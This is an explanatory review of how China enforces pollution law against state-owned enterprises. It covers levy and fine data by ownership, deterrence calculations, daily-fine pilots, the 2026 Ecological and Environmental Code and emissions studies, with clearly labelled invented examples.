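# Environmental enforcement against state-owned enterprises in China

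## How China owns, regulates and punishes polluting firms

The Chinese state writes the country's pollution law, employs the inspectors who enforce it, and owns many of the largest power generators, oil companies, steelworks and mines. It must therefore enforce the law on its own firms. A state-owned enterprise (SOE) is a firm that some level of government owns or controls. Environmental enforcement against SOEs means inspecting them, penalising them when they break the law, and making them correct the violation.

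SOEs might be expected either to follow environmental rules or to defy them. Eaton and Kostka (2017) point out in *Central Protectionism in China* that many SOE managers are also officials hoping for promotion, which should make them more willing than private owners to follow state directives. But these managers also have close ties to senior officials, who may shield them. Eaton and Kostka add that in earlier research, the usual violators were small private firms and former village enterprises.

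### Owners and ranks

A central SOE, such as the oil company Sinopec or the power generator Huaneng, answers to the national government, usually through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC). A local SOE answers to a province, city or county. Researchers at the Rotterdam School of Management, using 2008–2012 data on 1,425 listed companies, counted nine levels of administrative hierarchy in China. State-owned firms therefore have very different owners, and a finding about a county cement works may not apply to Sinopec.

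Collectively owned firms are a separate category that matters mainly in older data, because most have closed or become private. They legally belong to the residents of a township or village, or to a group of workers, but local governments ran many of them. A study that counts them as state firms covers a different set of polluters from one that leaves them out.

SASAC acts as owner of most central SOEs. It evaluates their senior managers each year together with the Communist Party's Organization Department. The environment ministry has no part in these evaluations, and Eaton and Kostka conclude that it has little leverage over the managers.

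Administrative rank weakens the regulator further. Every office and official in the Chinese state has a grade, and an agency has little power over a body of equal or higher grade. Ministries and provinces rank equally, followed by cities and then counties. A state firm's place in this order depends on the rank of its head. SASAC had about 120 firms in 2010, and according to Eaton and Kostka, the heads of 54 held full ministerial rank, a legacy of Premier Zhu Rongji's reorganisation of the central government in the late 1990s. A county inspector who finds a violation at one of these firms' plants is dealing with a company whose head ranks several grades above the county's own leaders.

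### Who controls the local bureaus

The environment ministry sets national policy and standards. Local environmental protection bureaus (EPBs) do most of the inspecting and fining. Local teams carry out more than 80 per cent of daily enforcement, according to Chambers' *Environmental Law 2025* (2025), a guide for legal practitioners. Money and staff are also heavily concentrated in local governments, according to Xu's *Environmental Governance*.

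For decades each EPB was a department of the government at its own level. The county government funded the county bureau and chose its director, but it also relied on local factories for revenue and jobs, and sometimes owned them. *Selective decentralization under the trend of centralization* (Xu, Wang and Luan, 2025) calls such local governments both "players and referees". According to the news outlet Sixth Tone, environmental agencies could normally get local funding only by proving that their projects would raise economic growth.

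The central government first tried to bypass the bureaus. In 2006 it set up six regional supervision centres that it funded and controlled. They could investigate violations but not punish them. Xu and colleagues describe a case from January 2012, when the South China centre finished a routine inspection of heavy-metal controls in Guangxi four days before a cadmium spill in the Longjiang River became a crisis. The centres still had some effect. Kostka and Nahm (2017), in *Central–Local Relations*, report their contributor Zhang's finding that direct leadership from the ministry curbed the falsification of local pollution data, though at high cost.

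In 2016 the government began to move control of the bureaus themselves upwards, in what Chinese officials call the vertical reform. Zhejiang Online's *省以下环保机构垂直管理改革试点意见发布*, a news summary of the pilot guidelines, gives the terms:

- The provincial environmental agency nominates the director and deputy directors of each city bureau. The city's Party committee still has a say, and the city's people's congress still formally appoints the director.
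- The county bureau becomes a branch of the city bureau, which manages it directly and appoints its leaders.
- The city pays the enforcement staff in its counties and covers their running costs.
- The province takes over the supervision of how city and county governments carry out environmental policy.

*Centralization and regulatory enforcement* (Kong and Liu, 2024) treats the first of these changes as a transfer of the power to appoint directors from the city to the province. Control of funding shifted less. County governments lost control of the inspectors who visit their own firms, but a city-owned steelworks is still regulated by a bureau that belongs to the city government and draws on city funds.

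The reform also caused practical problems, which *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources* documents through interviews with officials in five provinces in 2020 and 2021. In Hebei, branch staff spent at least a day a week travelling to get the city stamp required on every penalty notice. Some county staff did not meet the city's civil-service standards, so they stayed on the payroll of a county that no longer had much reason to support them. An official in Zhejiang said the bureau had lost standing and been moved from the front row at county meetings to the third, beside the county branches of SOEs.

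### The law from 1982 to 2026

China introduced its pollution levy, a charge on discharges, in 1982. Environmental protection bureaus assessed and collected the levy, so a bureau could be lenient with a firm when it calculated the bill and again when payment was due. An environmental tax replaced the levy in January 2018, and the tax authorities collect it.

In 2008 the government made the national environment agency a full ministry with a seat in the cabinet, as part of a wider reorganisation described in the Wilson Center's *A Way Toward a Super Ministry*. According to Eaton and Kostka, such upgrades were partly meant to narrow the gap in rank between regulators and SOE heads, but their interviewees in Beijing still complained about the gap afterwards. *Administrative Reform and Environmental Protection* (2019) found that listed firms in polluting industries lost value on the day of the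 event, relative to what overall market movements would predict. This suggests that investors expected higher compliance costs, but it does not show whether enforcement became stricter.

A revised Environmental Protection Law introduced daily fines in January 2015. Until then, paying a single fine was often cheaper for a firm than running its treatment equipment. Central environmental inspections began the same year, with the national leadership sending teams to check on provinces and, later, on central SOEs and ministries.

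The Ecological and Environmental Code took effect on 15 August 2026 (Xinhua, *China deploys five teams for latest batch of environmental inspections*, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the Code absorbs ten major environmental laws in full and leaves most others as separate laws. The Code is too recent for studies of its effects on SOEs, so existing research describes enforcement under the older laws.

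### A routine case

The procedure below follows the English text in NPC Observer's *Ecological and Environmental Code of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The code's main enforcement articles apply to any "enterprise, public institution, or any other producer or business operator", with no exception for state-owned firms.

Bureaus find violations through complaints, monitoring data and spot checks, for which they choose both the inspectors and the firms at random. Inspectors may enter the site, take samples, question staff and copy production records. They may also seal or seize equipment if serious pollution is likely or someone may destroy evidence. Article 53 lets a city bureau's branches inspect and impose penalties in their own name, so officials like those in Hebei should no longer have to travel to get a stamp.

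The bureau then orders the firm to correct the violation, and in more serious cases to limit or stop production. It also decides on a fine, and officials have a good deal of discretion because the ranges are wide. A firm that fails to monitor its own discharges faces a fine of 20,000 to 200,000 yuan. One that falsifies monitoring data faces 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and the people directly responsible face 50,000 to 200,000 yuan each. Under Article 1056 the bureau must punish repeat or malicious violations more heavily, and it may excuse a minor first violation that the firm promptly corrects.

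If a firm does not pay a fine, the bureau can ask a court to enforce it. Kostka and Nahm note that some officials have taken SOEs to court and frozen offenders' bank accounts, which suggests that they could not assume firms would pay.

The last step is correction. After fining a firm for unlawful discharge or dumping, the bureau must inspect it again. If the violation continues, the bureau may, but does not have to, add a fine equal to the original for every day, counting from the day after the correction order. An original fine of 200,000 yuan would grow by 200,000 yuan a day.

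Some articles apply to individuals as well as firms. Managers who are public officials, as many SOE heads are, face official sanctions when their firm breaks the law. Officials who fail to investigate a violation promptly risk a demerit or demotion. If a bureau does not impose a penalty that the law requires, a higher-level department may impose it directly.

### Three kinds of leniency

A bureau can favour a state firm by inspecting it less, giving it smaller penalties, or failing to collect fines or enforce correction orders. Each shows up differently in the data, and much of the disagreement about SOEs arises because studies measure different forms of favouritism.

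If inspectors do not inspect a firm, its violations never enter the record, so a firm with few fines may be clean or may not have been inspected. Emissions measurements that do not depend on inspections can help distinguish the two.

Smaller penalties are visible in the record but hard to interpret. SOEs tend to be large, and large plants may receive larger fines simply because they discharge more. A fair test compares firms of similar size that committed similar violations. It should also compare types of penalty, because a bureau may fine a state firm in full but spare it a shutdown that it would order for a private competitor.

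Uncollected fines and ignored orders make a lenient bureau look strict. Only payment records, follow-up inspections or later emissions data reveal the problem. Different measures of enforcement can also give different results for the same firm. A big central SOE might be inspected more than nearby private firms and receive more fines as a result, but pay fewer of them.

### Measuring the effect of a reform

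Emissions and fines change from year to year for many reasons, so a fall after a reform does not show that the reform caused it. Many studies of Chinese enforcement therefore use a difference-in-differences comparison. They take the change in a group the policy affected and subtract the change in a group it did not affect, or had not yet affected.

In this invented example, City A adopts a stricter rule on fines and City B does not. The figures, also invented, are the average plant's yearly sulphur dioxide emissions in tonnes.

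| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A (new rule) | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| City B (no new rule) | 90 | 85 | −5 |

Emissions fell by 20 tonnes in City A, which adopted the rule, and by 5 tonnes in City B, which did not. The estimated effect is −20 − (−5) = −15 tonnes. City A can start with higher emissions, but the method assumes that without the rule its emissions would have changed by the same amount as City B's. This is called the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can check whether emissions in the two cities moved together in earlier years, but they cannot observe what would have happened in City A without the rule. The estimate is also wrong if another policy affected only City A in the same year, or if firms moved production from City A to City B.

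Studies of ownership often compare state firms with private firms. When a policy applies to both, this comparison shows only which group responded more. If both cut their emissions by the same amount, the difference between them is zero, even though the policy worked.

*Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources* applies the method to the vertical reform, using data from 271 cities from 2015 to 2018. The reform covered 11 cities in Hebei in 2017 and 98 cities in eight other provinces in 2018, and the other 162 served as the comparison. Cities under the reform had about 3 per cent less air pollution on an index that combines sulphur dioxide and industrial dust. The number of cases that ended in punishment did not rise, but after the reform each additional air-pollution penalty was associated with a fall of about 700 tonnes in sulphur dioxide, compared with no measurable fall before it. The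 study's explanation is that inspectors had escaped local pressure and their cases had begun to deter polluters.

That reading is plausible, but most of the reformed cities had only one year of data after the change, although adding 2019 did not alter the result. The emissions figures are also official ones, which local governments can manipulate. Because the results are averages for whole cities, they do not show which firms cleaned up. The study cautions that large SOEs may still be able to influence the higher levels of government that now control the inspectors, while smaller polluters may not.

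## Levies, fines and shutdown orders compared by ownership

If large state firms have influence over the officials who regulate them, they should be able to pay less. The pollution levy is a good test of this because a national formula set what each plant owed. Researchers can divide what each plant paid by what it owed, then compare the ratios for state, collective and private plants. Fines are harder to compare because bureaus have discretion over the amount.

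### Levy payments in Zhenjiang, 1993–1997

*Incomplete Enforcement of Pollution Regulation* (Wang, Mamingi and colleagues, 2003) compares water-pollution levies by ownership in Zhenjiang, an industrial city of about 3 million people on the Yangtze. The city's environmental protection bureau gave the researchers access to data on 734 plants, most of them small or medium-sized. SOEs made up 32 per cent of the yearly observations and collectively owned firms 60 per cent. The study does not separate central SOEs from local ones.

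The formula produced a charge for each pollutant a plant discharged above the legal standard, but the plant owed only the charge for the pollutant that exceeded its standard by the most. It could later get back up to 80 per cent of the money to spend on pollution control. The local authorities could use the other 20 per cent, so the bureau had a reason to collect. But it could not force plants to pay in full, and Wang and colleagues describe the amount paid as the outcome of bargaining.

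On average, plants paid about 96 per cent of what they owed. The researchers estimated how the share paid varied with ownership, controlling for profit, spending on pollution control, past refunds, complaints, inspections, discharges, and whether a plant made textiles or chemicals. They ran the estimate twice, measuring water pollution once by suspended solids and once by chemical oxygen demand (COD), which indicates how much organic matter is in the water.

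| Ownership | Difference from private plants (suspended solids) | Difference from private plants (COD) |
|---|---|---|
| State | −0.061 | −0.073 |
| Collective | −0.084 | −0.120 |
| Joint venture | −0.042 | −0.058 |

On a bill of 100,000 yuan, a state plant would have paid about 6,000 to 7,000 yuan less than a comparable private plant, and a collective plant about 8,000 to 12,000 yuan less. The joint-venture estimates are too imprecise to rely on. Public pressure from complaints, accidents or conflicts with residents raised the share of its bill that a plant paid by 5 to 7 percentage points, about as much as state ownership lowered it.

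Wang and colleagues conclude that private firms had less bargaining power than SOEs. The main weakness of this conclusion is the small number of private plants in their data. State, collective and joint-venture plants account for about 99 per cent of the 1,955 observations, which leaves roughly 20 from private plants. The regressions used fewer than 400 observations, because many plants lacked some of the necessary data. If private plants had the same share of that smaller sample, the comparison rests on about four private observations.

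The data contain far more state and collective plants than other plants. State plants paid 2 to 5 percentage points more than collective ones, though the study does not test whether this gap could be due to chance. Since local governments ran many collective firms, closeness to a local government may have helped a plant more than state ownership did.

The study's appendix also casts some doubt on the idea that state plants bargained their way out of cleaning up. State plants discharged less relative to their standards than private plants did, and the estimates for collective plants fall in between. Wang and colleagues call these results "indicative rather than definitive", and the COD estimate for state plants is implausibly large, at −36.7 on a measure that averaged only 1.6, but the direction is the same for both pollutants. A plant can pay a smaller share of its bill and still pollute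 less, so emissions data, rather than payment rates, are needed to tell whether state firms are dirtier.

The test also misses any leniency in calculating the bill. Wang and colleagues treat the amount owed as non-negotiable because a national formula set it, but the formula depended on discharge figures. If officials recorded too little pollution at a favoured plant, the plant would be undercharged even if it paid its bill in full.

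Evidence from outside Zhenjiang supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In 2004, unlisted firms with some state ownership paid lower levies relative to their total assets than other unlisted firms. The difference was smaller in more developed provinces, which suggests that poorer provinces made more concessions to protect growth and jobs. But assets are a poor substitute for the amount owed. A state firm with expensive equipment and low emissions would have a low ratio even if it paid its levy in full. The figures also cover only firms that paid something, so they miss any firm whose levy the bureau waived entirely.

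### The shutdown orders of 2016

A shutdown order can cost a firm far more than a levy or a fine. For *Environmental Clientelism*, a study of how private firms lobby local officials, Li and Zhan (2023) collected 46,206 penalty cases that provincial and city bureaus had reported for 2016. In 963 of them, about 2 per cent, the bureau closed the business temporarily or permanently. Private companies received 759 of these orders and individual businesses, such as family workshops, received 129, which together make up 92.2 per cent. SOEs received 6.2 per cent, or about 60.

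Li and Zhan present these figures as evidence that the crackdown fell mainly on private industry, and in absolute numbers it did. The figures do not show that bureaus were biased, because they leave out how many firms of each kind existed and how often they broke the law (the base-rate problem). The table below combines the real numbers of shutdowns, 888 private and about 60 state, with invented numbers of serious violations.

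| Invented case | Private violations | SOE violations | Private violations ending in shutdown | SOE violations ending in shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,880 | 600 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 8,880 | 1,200 | 10% | 5% |
| C | 8,880 | 200 | 10% | 30% |

The 92.2 per cent figure is consistent with all three cases. The bureaus treat both groups alike in case A, are half as likely to close an SOE as a private firm in case B, and are three times as likely in case C. They were even-handed if private firms committed about 15 serious violations for every one by an SOE. This ratio is possible because China has a very large number of small private workshops, but the study gives no figure for it.

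Even an accurate count of violations would not be enough to isolate the effect of ownership, because SOEs tend to be larger. Suppose a bureau ignores ownership but closes 20 per cent of small violators and 2 per cent of large ones. If 900 of 1,000 private violators are small and 100 are large, the bureau closes 182. If 100 of 1,000 state violators are small and 900 are large, it closes 38. Private violators would be almost five times as likely to be closed, solely because more of them are small.

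Officials can have good reasons to treat small plants more severely. A workshop with no treatment equipment may be unable to operate legally, while a power station with a broken filter can repair it. But officials may also spare large plants because they employ more people and pay more tax. That would be favouritism, and it would benefit large private firms as well as SOEs.

Li and Zhan's sample may also be unrepresentative. *Environment penalty cases on the decline* (Hou, 2024) reports that the environment ministry counted 833,000 penalty cases from 2016 to 2020, or about 167,000 a year. Li and Zhan's cases amount to little more than a quarter of that yearly average. If the bureaus that published their cases oversaw unusually many private firms, the sample would overstate private firms' share of cases nationwide.

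### When it pays to pollute

How much does it matter if a bureau fines a state firm less? That depends on whether fines give any firm a reason to comply. The standard way to work this out is to multiply the chance of punishment by its size and compare the result with the cost of compliance. A firm that cares only about money will pollute if

chance of a fine × size of the fine < cost of compliance.

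Hu, Wang and Wu (2024) estimate in *How Transplanted Institutions Diverge* that, before fines rose in China, a violating firm had a 4.75 per cent chance of inspection in a given period, taken here as a year. The average fine was then 0.3467 per cent of a firm's annual sales. They use about 1 per cent of output as the cost of compliance, based on what Chinese firms invested in treatment equipment.

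A firm with sales of 100 million yuan a year would therefore pay about 1 million yuan to comply. If it polluted, it would risk a fine of 346,700 yuan. Its expected fine would be 0.0475 × 346,700, or about 16,500 yuan, so complying would cost roughly 60 times as much as polluting.

Even if inspectors were certain to catch the firm, the fine would be only about a third of the cost of compliance. If the chance of inspection stayed the same, the fine would have to reach about 21 million yuan, or 21 per cent of annual sales, for the firm to break even by complying.

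Hu and colleagues chose the 4.75 per cent figure so that their model would produce the share of firms that bureaus actually fined, rather than by counting visits. It is therefore closer to the chance that a violator gets caught and fined than to the chance of being inspected, so it does not contradict the average of almost eight inspections a year at plants in Zhenjiang.

Favouritism lowers an expected fine that is already very low. If a state firm pays 6 per cent less in fines than a private firm, similar to the gap in Zhenjiang's levies, its expected fine falls from about 16,500 yuan to 15,500. If inspectors are also half as likely to catch it, the figure falls to about 7,700. Neither change affects the firm's decision, because even a private competitor that gets no favours would save almost 1 million yuan by polluting. Lenient fining was unfair to private firms, but when fines were this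 low it probably explained little of the pollution from state firms.

A two-day shutdown would cost the same firm more in lost sales than the average fine, since it sells about 274,000 yuan of goods a day. A month-long shutdown would cost it about 8 million yuan in sales, although it would save some of its production costs. If bureaus did spare SOEs from shutdowns, that mattered much more than a discount on fines, which makes the gaps in the 2016 data a bigger problem.

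The calculation also assumes that whoever decides to pollute bears the cost. At an SOE, the firm pays the fine, and the manager may care more about output targets and promotion, so a fine that would deter a private owner might not deter the manager.

### Larger fines in Chongqing and Shenzhen

Daily fines were meant to change this calculation. Chongqing introduced them in 2007 and Shenzhen in 2010, several years before the national law. As under the later national rule, a plant faced daily fines only if a second inspection found it still breaking the law. The second inspection came unannounced within 30 days of the first, and the bureau repeated the process until the plant complied. Shenzhen capped the fine at 10,000 yuan a day, while Chongqing could charge between 10,000 and 100,000.

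Thirty days of fines would cost the firm in the example 10.4 million yuan, more than ten times the annual cost of compliance. Even three days would cost slightly more than complying for a year. A firm that the bureau has already caught is also much more likely to be punished, because the inspector has promised to return.

In Chongqing, firms had corrected only 4.8 per cent of violations after an initial fine. The correction rate rose to 69 per cent in 2010 and 95.5 per cent by the end of 2014. But other policies also changed over those years, so Hu and colleagues looked for a better comparison. They combined penalty records with data on the emissions, sales and treatment equipment of 3,883 firms in the two cities and in neighbouring ones. They used a difference-in-differences method to compare firms penalised under the daily-fine rule with penalised firms elsewhere and with firms that had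 received no penalty.

Firms that paid ordinary fines went on polluting as before, as did firms in the pilot cities that had not yet received a penalty. But once a firm in a pilot city had received a penalty and faced daily fines, its COD emissions fell by 62.8 per cent and its sulphur dioxide emissions by 29.6 per cent. These results closely match the deterrence calculation, in which firms had little reason to respond to an expected fine of 16,500 yuan but good reason to avoid a near-certain bill of several million.

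Firms cut their pollution in different ways:

- Large firms with no plants elsewhere installed more treatment equipment. They polluted less for each yuan of sales, and their sales grew.
- Small firms mostly produced less. They did not add equipment or become cleaner for each yuan of sales.
- Firms with affiliates outside the region moved production to them. Emissions fell at the penalised plant and rose at the affiliates.

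Because of the last response, the fall in the pilot cities overstates the national benefit. That response could matter for large state groups, which often have plants in several provinces, but the study divides firms by size and affiliates rather than by ownership. It therefore shows that large fines work, but not whether bureaus imposed them equally on state firms.

Two further checks support the main result. Hu and colleagues found no similar effect when they treated neighbouring cities as if they had adopted the rule. They also looked at Ningxia, a north-western region that wrote daily fines into its regulations in 2009 but did not impose one until 2015. Firms there did not change their behaviour in response to the rule alone.

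The emissions figures come from the firms' own reports, and a firm facing daily fines has a strong reason to underreport its pollution. Some of the reported fall may therefore be false, but the new treatment equipment at large firms suggests that much of it was real.

Because the daily fines apply only after a first offence, they do little to deter firms that have never been caught. American law allows regulators to fine firms for each day of a violation from the start. Hu and colleagues modelled both designs, assuming 30 days of fines. Under the American design, 54 per cent of firms complied and emissions fell by 7.3 per cent compared with ordinary fines. Under the Chinese design, at most 49 per cent complied and emissions fell by less than 2 per cent. The American design reduced output slightly more, by 0.1 per cent against 0.04 per cent.

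The Ecological and Environmental Code keeps the two-visit design and leaves the daily fine to the bureau's discretion, so the bureau can do a firm a bigger favour by not imposing it. In the example, polluting would still save a firm money if it expected the bureau to impose 30 days of fines less than about one time in ten. A state firm with friends in the city government might be more willing than a private firm to take that chance.

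Kong and Liu's study of the vertical reform also uses firm-level penalty data. According to Hu and colleagues, it found that firms faced more frequent and larger penalties after the reform. This suggests that local control had held penalties down, though it does not show that state firms had benefited most.

### The dispute over excessive fines

Larger fines deter firms only if officials are willing to impose them. *Seeking Answers to the Issue of Excessive Punishments for Minor Offenses* (Wang, 2025), an article in the magazine Caixin Weekly, gives the example of firms that start operating before their pollution controls have passed inspection. In 2017 the government raised the minimum fine for this offence to 200,000 yuan. The table shows what happened in one province.

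| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty cases | 1,840 | 382 |
| Total fines | 72 million yuan | 88 million yuan |
| Average fine | about 39,000 yuan | about 230,000 yuan |

The average fine became almost six times as large, but the number of cases fell by 79 per cent. If firms committed the same number of violations in both years, the expected fine per violation rose by only 22 per cent, because officials offset most of the increase by taking fewer cases. If the higher fine persuaded many firms to comply, the chance of punishment fell by less than 79 per cent. The case numbers alone do not show which explanation is right.

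There is the same disagreement about why penalties fell nationally. Hou reports that bureaus imposed just over 80,000 penalties in 2023, 66 per cent fewer than at the peak in 2017. Zhao Qunying, the head of the environment ministry's enforcement bureau, attributed the fall to better compliance. In Caixin's *Tackling China's Heavy-Handed Environmental Pollution Penalties* (2025), enforcement officers attributed it to their own reluctance to use the harshest penalties. The average fine meanwhile rose from about 40,000 yuan in 2015 to about 80,000. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the sudden fall in the provincial figures just after the minimum rose suggests that official reluctance played a large part.

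If officers apply a high minimum penalty to a trivial offence, a court may find it disproportionate, but if they let the firm off, their superiors may accuse them of neglecting their duty. In one dispute Wang describes, a local government upheld a 600,000 yuan fine in December 2023, and negotiations through a court later reduced it to 200,000 yuan.

Minimum fines also fall hardest on small businesses. A fine of 200,000 yuan is 10 per cent of annual sales for a workshop that sells 2 million yuan of goods, and 0.02 per cent for a firm that sells 1 billion. A bureau that applied the same minimum to everyone would hurt small private firms far more than large SOEs, even without favouritism. Caixin calculates that a new business could owe more than 450,000 yuan in combined fines for procedural violations before it begins operating. One bureau fined a small printing and packaging company nearly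 300,000 yuan and its owner another 50,000, and the owner considered closing the business.

These complaints became a major issue when the legislature published a draft of the Code in April 2025. The most controversial article, which critics nicknamed the "death penalty clause", covered firms that face criminal prosecution for discharging pollutants while evading supervision. The bureau would have to revoke the firm's permit and close the firm permanently. Evading supervision could include running treatment equipment abnormally, so officers feared that an accidental breakdown might count. An official at the Pingyang branch of Wenzhou's bureau warned that such a severe penalty could discourage enforcement.

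Some legal scholars defended heavy penalties, arguing that breaking environmental law had been too cheap for too long. Before the pilots, a typical fine was far below the cost of compliance, which supports their argument. This justifies large fines on firms that save money by polluting, but not a 200,000 yuan minimum for a paperwork offence that harms nobody.

Local governments had already begun to soften the rules. By 2025, environmental agencies in 26 provinces had lists of minor offences that they would not punish. A draft list for the Yangtze River Delta includes failing to keep a record of industrial waste, if the firm corrects the problem in time and causes no harm. Caixin's *China Revises Environmental Code to Correct Excessive Fines* (2025) describes a similar list issued by Shanxi province in June 2025.

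The legislature responded in the later drafts. The second draft required penalties to match the facts, nature, circumstances and harm of each violation. Li Hongzhong, a vice-chairman of the legislature's standing committee, presented the final draft in March 2026 and said that it raised some fines and varied penalties by circumstances and type of offender.

Caixin's *China Enacts Historic Environmental Code to Police Green Development* (2026) reports that the final Code did not cut every fine. Illegal disposal of hazardous waste now carries a fine of 200,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million in severe cases. The Code lowers the minimum fine for labelling errors but does not resolve some cases in which a firm can receive several overlapping fines.

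The draft had set a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for anyone who broke the rules on plastic bags and other single-use plastics. The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee agreed that individual traders should face lower fines than companies and public institutions. This distinction depends on the offender's legal form, not on state ownership, so small private companies do not benefit from it.

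For most offences, relief for small firms still depends on officials' discretion, which could also help a well-connected SOE. One safeguard is to publish the method for setting fines, as Beijing proposes to do in its draft standards for applying the Code. Beijing Ecology and Environment Bureau's explanatory note, *关于《北京市生态环境行政处罚裁量权基准（2026年版）》（征求意见稿）的编制说明*, promises clear rules and calculation methods within legal limits. If the bureau also published the facts of each case, researchers could work out what a state firm should have paid and compare it with the actual fine, much as Wang and colleagues did with levies in Zhenjiang.

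## Whether state-owned firms pollute more or clean up less

Penalty records show how bureaus treat firms, but not how much those firms pollute. A bureau can be lenient with a clean state-owned plant, as may have happened with the levies in Zhenjiang, or fine a dirty one every year without reducing its pollution.

Most research on emissions by ownership concerns sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that causes acid rain and irritates the lungs. Plants can use scrubbers to capture it before it leaves the chimney. Researchers may compare total emissions, emission intensity (emissions per unit of output) or removal rates (the share of the gas produced that a plant captures). These measures can rank the same plants differently.

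| | State power station | Private factory |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide produced | 10,000 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Captured | 7,000 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Emitted | 3,000 tonnes | 80 tonnes |
| Sales | 1,000 million yuan | 80 million yuan |
| Intensity (tonnes per million yuan) | 3 | 1 |
| Removal rate | 70% | 20% |

The factory looks cleaner on total emissions and intensity, and the power station looks cleaner on its removal rate.

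SOEs usually have higher pollution intensity than private firms. Le, Zhang and colleagues, in *Ownership structure and air pollution*, found that the difference was significant. Zhang (2021), in *Industrial Ownership and Environmental Performance Revisited*, reviews several older studies that also found higher intensity in SOEs. In one that used data from 1993, SOEs had the highest intensity and collectively owned firms did better than private ones. *Are capitalists green?* (2018) reports that private firms also emitted less carbon dioxide, using provincial data from 1992 to 2010. But few plants capture carbon dioxide, so that result mostly reflects how much coal firms burned and is little evidence of whether they obeyed pollution rules.

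These comparisons between state-owned and private firms mix the effect of ownership with the effect of industry, because SOEs are concentrated in some of the most polluting industries. By Zhang's figures, SOEs earned 86 per cent of revenue in thermal power and 55 per cent in iron and steel in 2009, while their share of all industrial revenue stayed near 29 per cent after 2005. A private power station might be just as dirty as a state-owned one. A better test is how each kind of firm responds when the government orders it to cut pollution.

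### The soft budget constraint

One reason to expect a weak response from SOEs is the soft budget constraint, a term coined by the Hungarian economist János Kornai. A firm's budget constraint is hard if losses can bankrupt it and soft if it expects the government or a state bank to rescue it. Managers who expect a rescue have less reason to worry about costs.

Suppose a plant must either pay 1 million yuan a year in pollution charges or spend 600,000 yuan on treatment. A private owner saves 400,000 yuan by treating the pollution. A state firm that expects the government to cover 80 per cent of either bill expects to pay only 200,000 yuan in charges or 120,000 for treatment. Treatment then saves it only 80,000 yuan, which the manager may decide is not worth the trouble.

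State support can also lead firms to pollute less. Ye and Zhao (2014), in *Environmental Regulation in a Mixed Economy*, note the argument that soft budgets make state firms more willing to lose money on pollution control. A state firm that can borrow cheaply from a state bank to buy a scrubber, but must pay its own fines, has more reason to clean up than its private competitor.

In Ye and Zhao's own model, a state firm cares about both profit and social welfare. When the tax on a tonne of pollution is lower than the cost of removing it, a private firm pays the tax and pollutes. The state firm removes the pollution if

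weight on profit < (damage − removal cost) ÷ (damage − tax),

with all three amounts measured per tonne. If a tonne does 10,000 yuan of damage, costs 6,000 yuan to remove and carries a tax of 2,000 yuan, the right-hand side is 4,000 ÷ 8,000, or 0.5. The state firm cleans up if profit carries less than half the weight in its decisions.

A manager who wants a government career gives profit no weight in this model, because the government rewards social welfare. That assumption may be too generous for central SOEs, since the environment ministry has no part in evaluating their managers. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether SOEs should respond more or less than private firms.

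### City evidence on the 2006 targets

The government aimed to cut national sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 per cent in 2001–2005 and again in 2006–2010. Maurel and Pernet (2020), in *New Evidence on the Soft Budget Constraint*, calculate that emissions rose by 45 per cent in the first period and fell by 13 per cent in the second. They attribute the turnaround to a change in incentives from 2006, when the central government gave explicit targets to the cities it had singled out for sulphur control, and local officials' promotion depended partly on meeting them.

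Maurel and Pernet used data from 2002 to 2007 on 228 cities, 140 of them target cities. They compared emissions before and after the policy change, between target cities and other cities, and between heavily polluting and cleaner industries. The comparison between industries adds a third difference to the usual difference-in-differences method and removes the effect of anything that changed emissions across a whole city. They then estimated how the policy's effect varied with SOEs' share of each industry's output.

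The table applies their estimates to industries with different state shares. It shows the percentage change in a heavily polluting industry's emissions relative to cleaner industries, converted from a logarithmic scale.

| SOE share of the industry's output | Estimated effect of the policy |
|---|---|
| 1.3% | −24% |
| 14% | −11% |
| 33% | +15% |

Maurel and Pernet describe the policy as 42 per cent less effective in state-dominated industries, but that figure is the gap, on a logarithmic scale, between the least and most state-dominated industries. The gap is larger than the cut in the least state-dominated industries, so the estimates imply that the most state-dominated industries made no cut.

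There are several reasons to doubt so strong a result. Most of the gap between target cities and others seems to have opened before the policy began. Maurel and Pernet estimated this gap for each year from 2002. Polluting industries in target cities were already about 34 per cent lower in 2003 and 2005, compared with 40 per cent in 2006 and 37 per cent in 2007. The earlier gaps were not statistically significant, which Maurel and Pernet take as support for parallel trends, but the estimates are imprecise.

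Maurel and Pernet's separate estimate for state-dominated industries is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from a fall in emissions of about 30 per cent to a rise of about 75 per cent. Private-dominated industries cut emissions by about 22 per cent, which is well inside that range. Because they measured ownership for whole industries, the data cannot show whether state or private plants within an industry were responsible for its emissions.

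For the journal version, also titled *New evidence on the soft budget constraint* (2020), Maurel and Pernet changed the design to use differences in targets between provinces. Cities where SOEs were less dominant cut emissions by an average of 4.9 per cent in response to the targets, while those with a strong SOE presence did not cut them substantially. Poverty does not seem to explain the difference, because median income per person was higher in the SOE-dominated cities.

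Maurel and Pernet interpret the pattern as a sign of soft budget constraints, but lenient enforcement would produce the same pattern. They partly recognise this when they consider whether a few large firms can bargain more easily with local officials. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know which firms expected a rescue and which expected the bureau not to enforce the rules.

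### Firm evidence on the same policy

Studies of individual firms, however, have found larger emissions cuts at SOEs. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *State ownership and cost‐effectiveness of environmental policies*, found that SOEs reduced emissions more than private firms in response to government pollution targets, mainly by investing in pollution control, while private firms mainly produced less. Bu (2025), in *How Effective is China's SO2 Emissions Regulation?*, a doctoral thesis on the 2006 policy, also found larger cuts among state-owned firms and among large ones.

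Fan and colleagues also estimated that the marginal abatement cost, the cost of removing one more tonne of pollution, was more than nine times as high at an average private firm as at an average SOE. If the next tonne cost an SOE 1,000 yuan to remove, it would cost a private firm over 9,000. Shifting one tonne of required cuts from the private firm to the SOE would then save more than 8,000 yuan and leave total pollution unchanged.

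SOEs may have cut pollution more than private firms and still have been treated leniently, because they could have cut much more before further cuts cost them as much as they cost private firms. A government trying to minimise the total cost of the clean-up would have made SOEs cut more.

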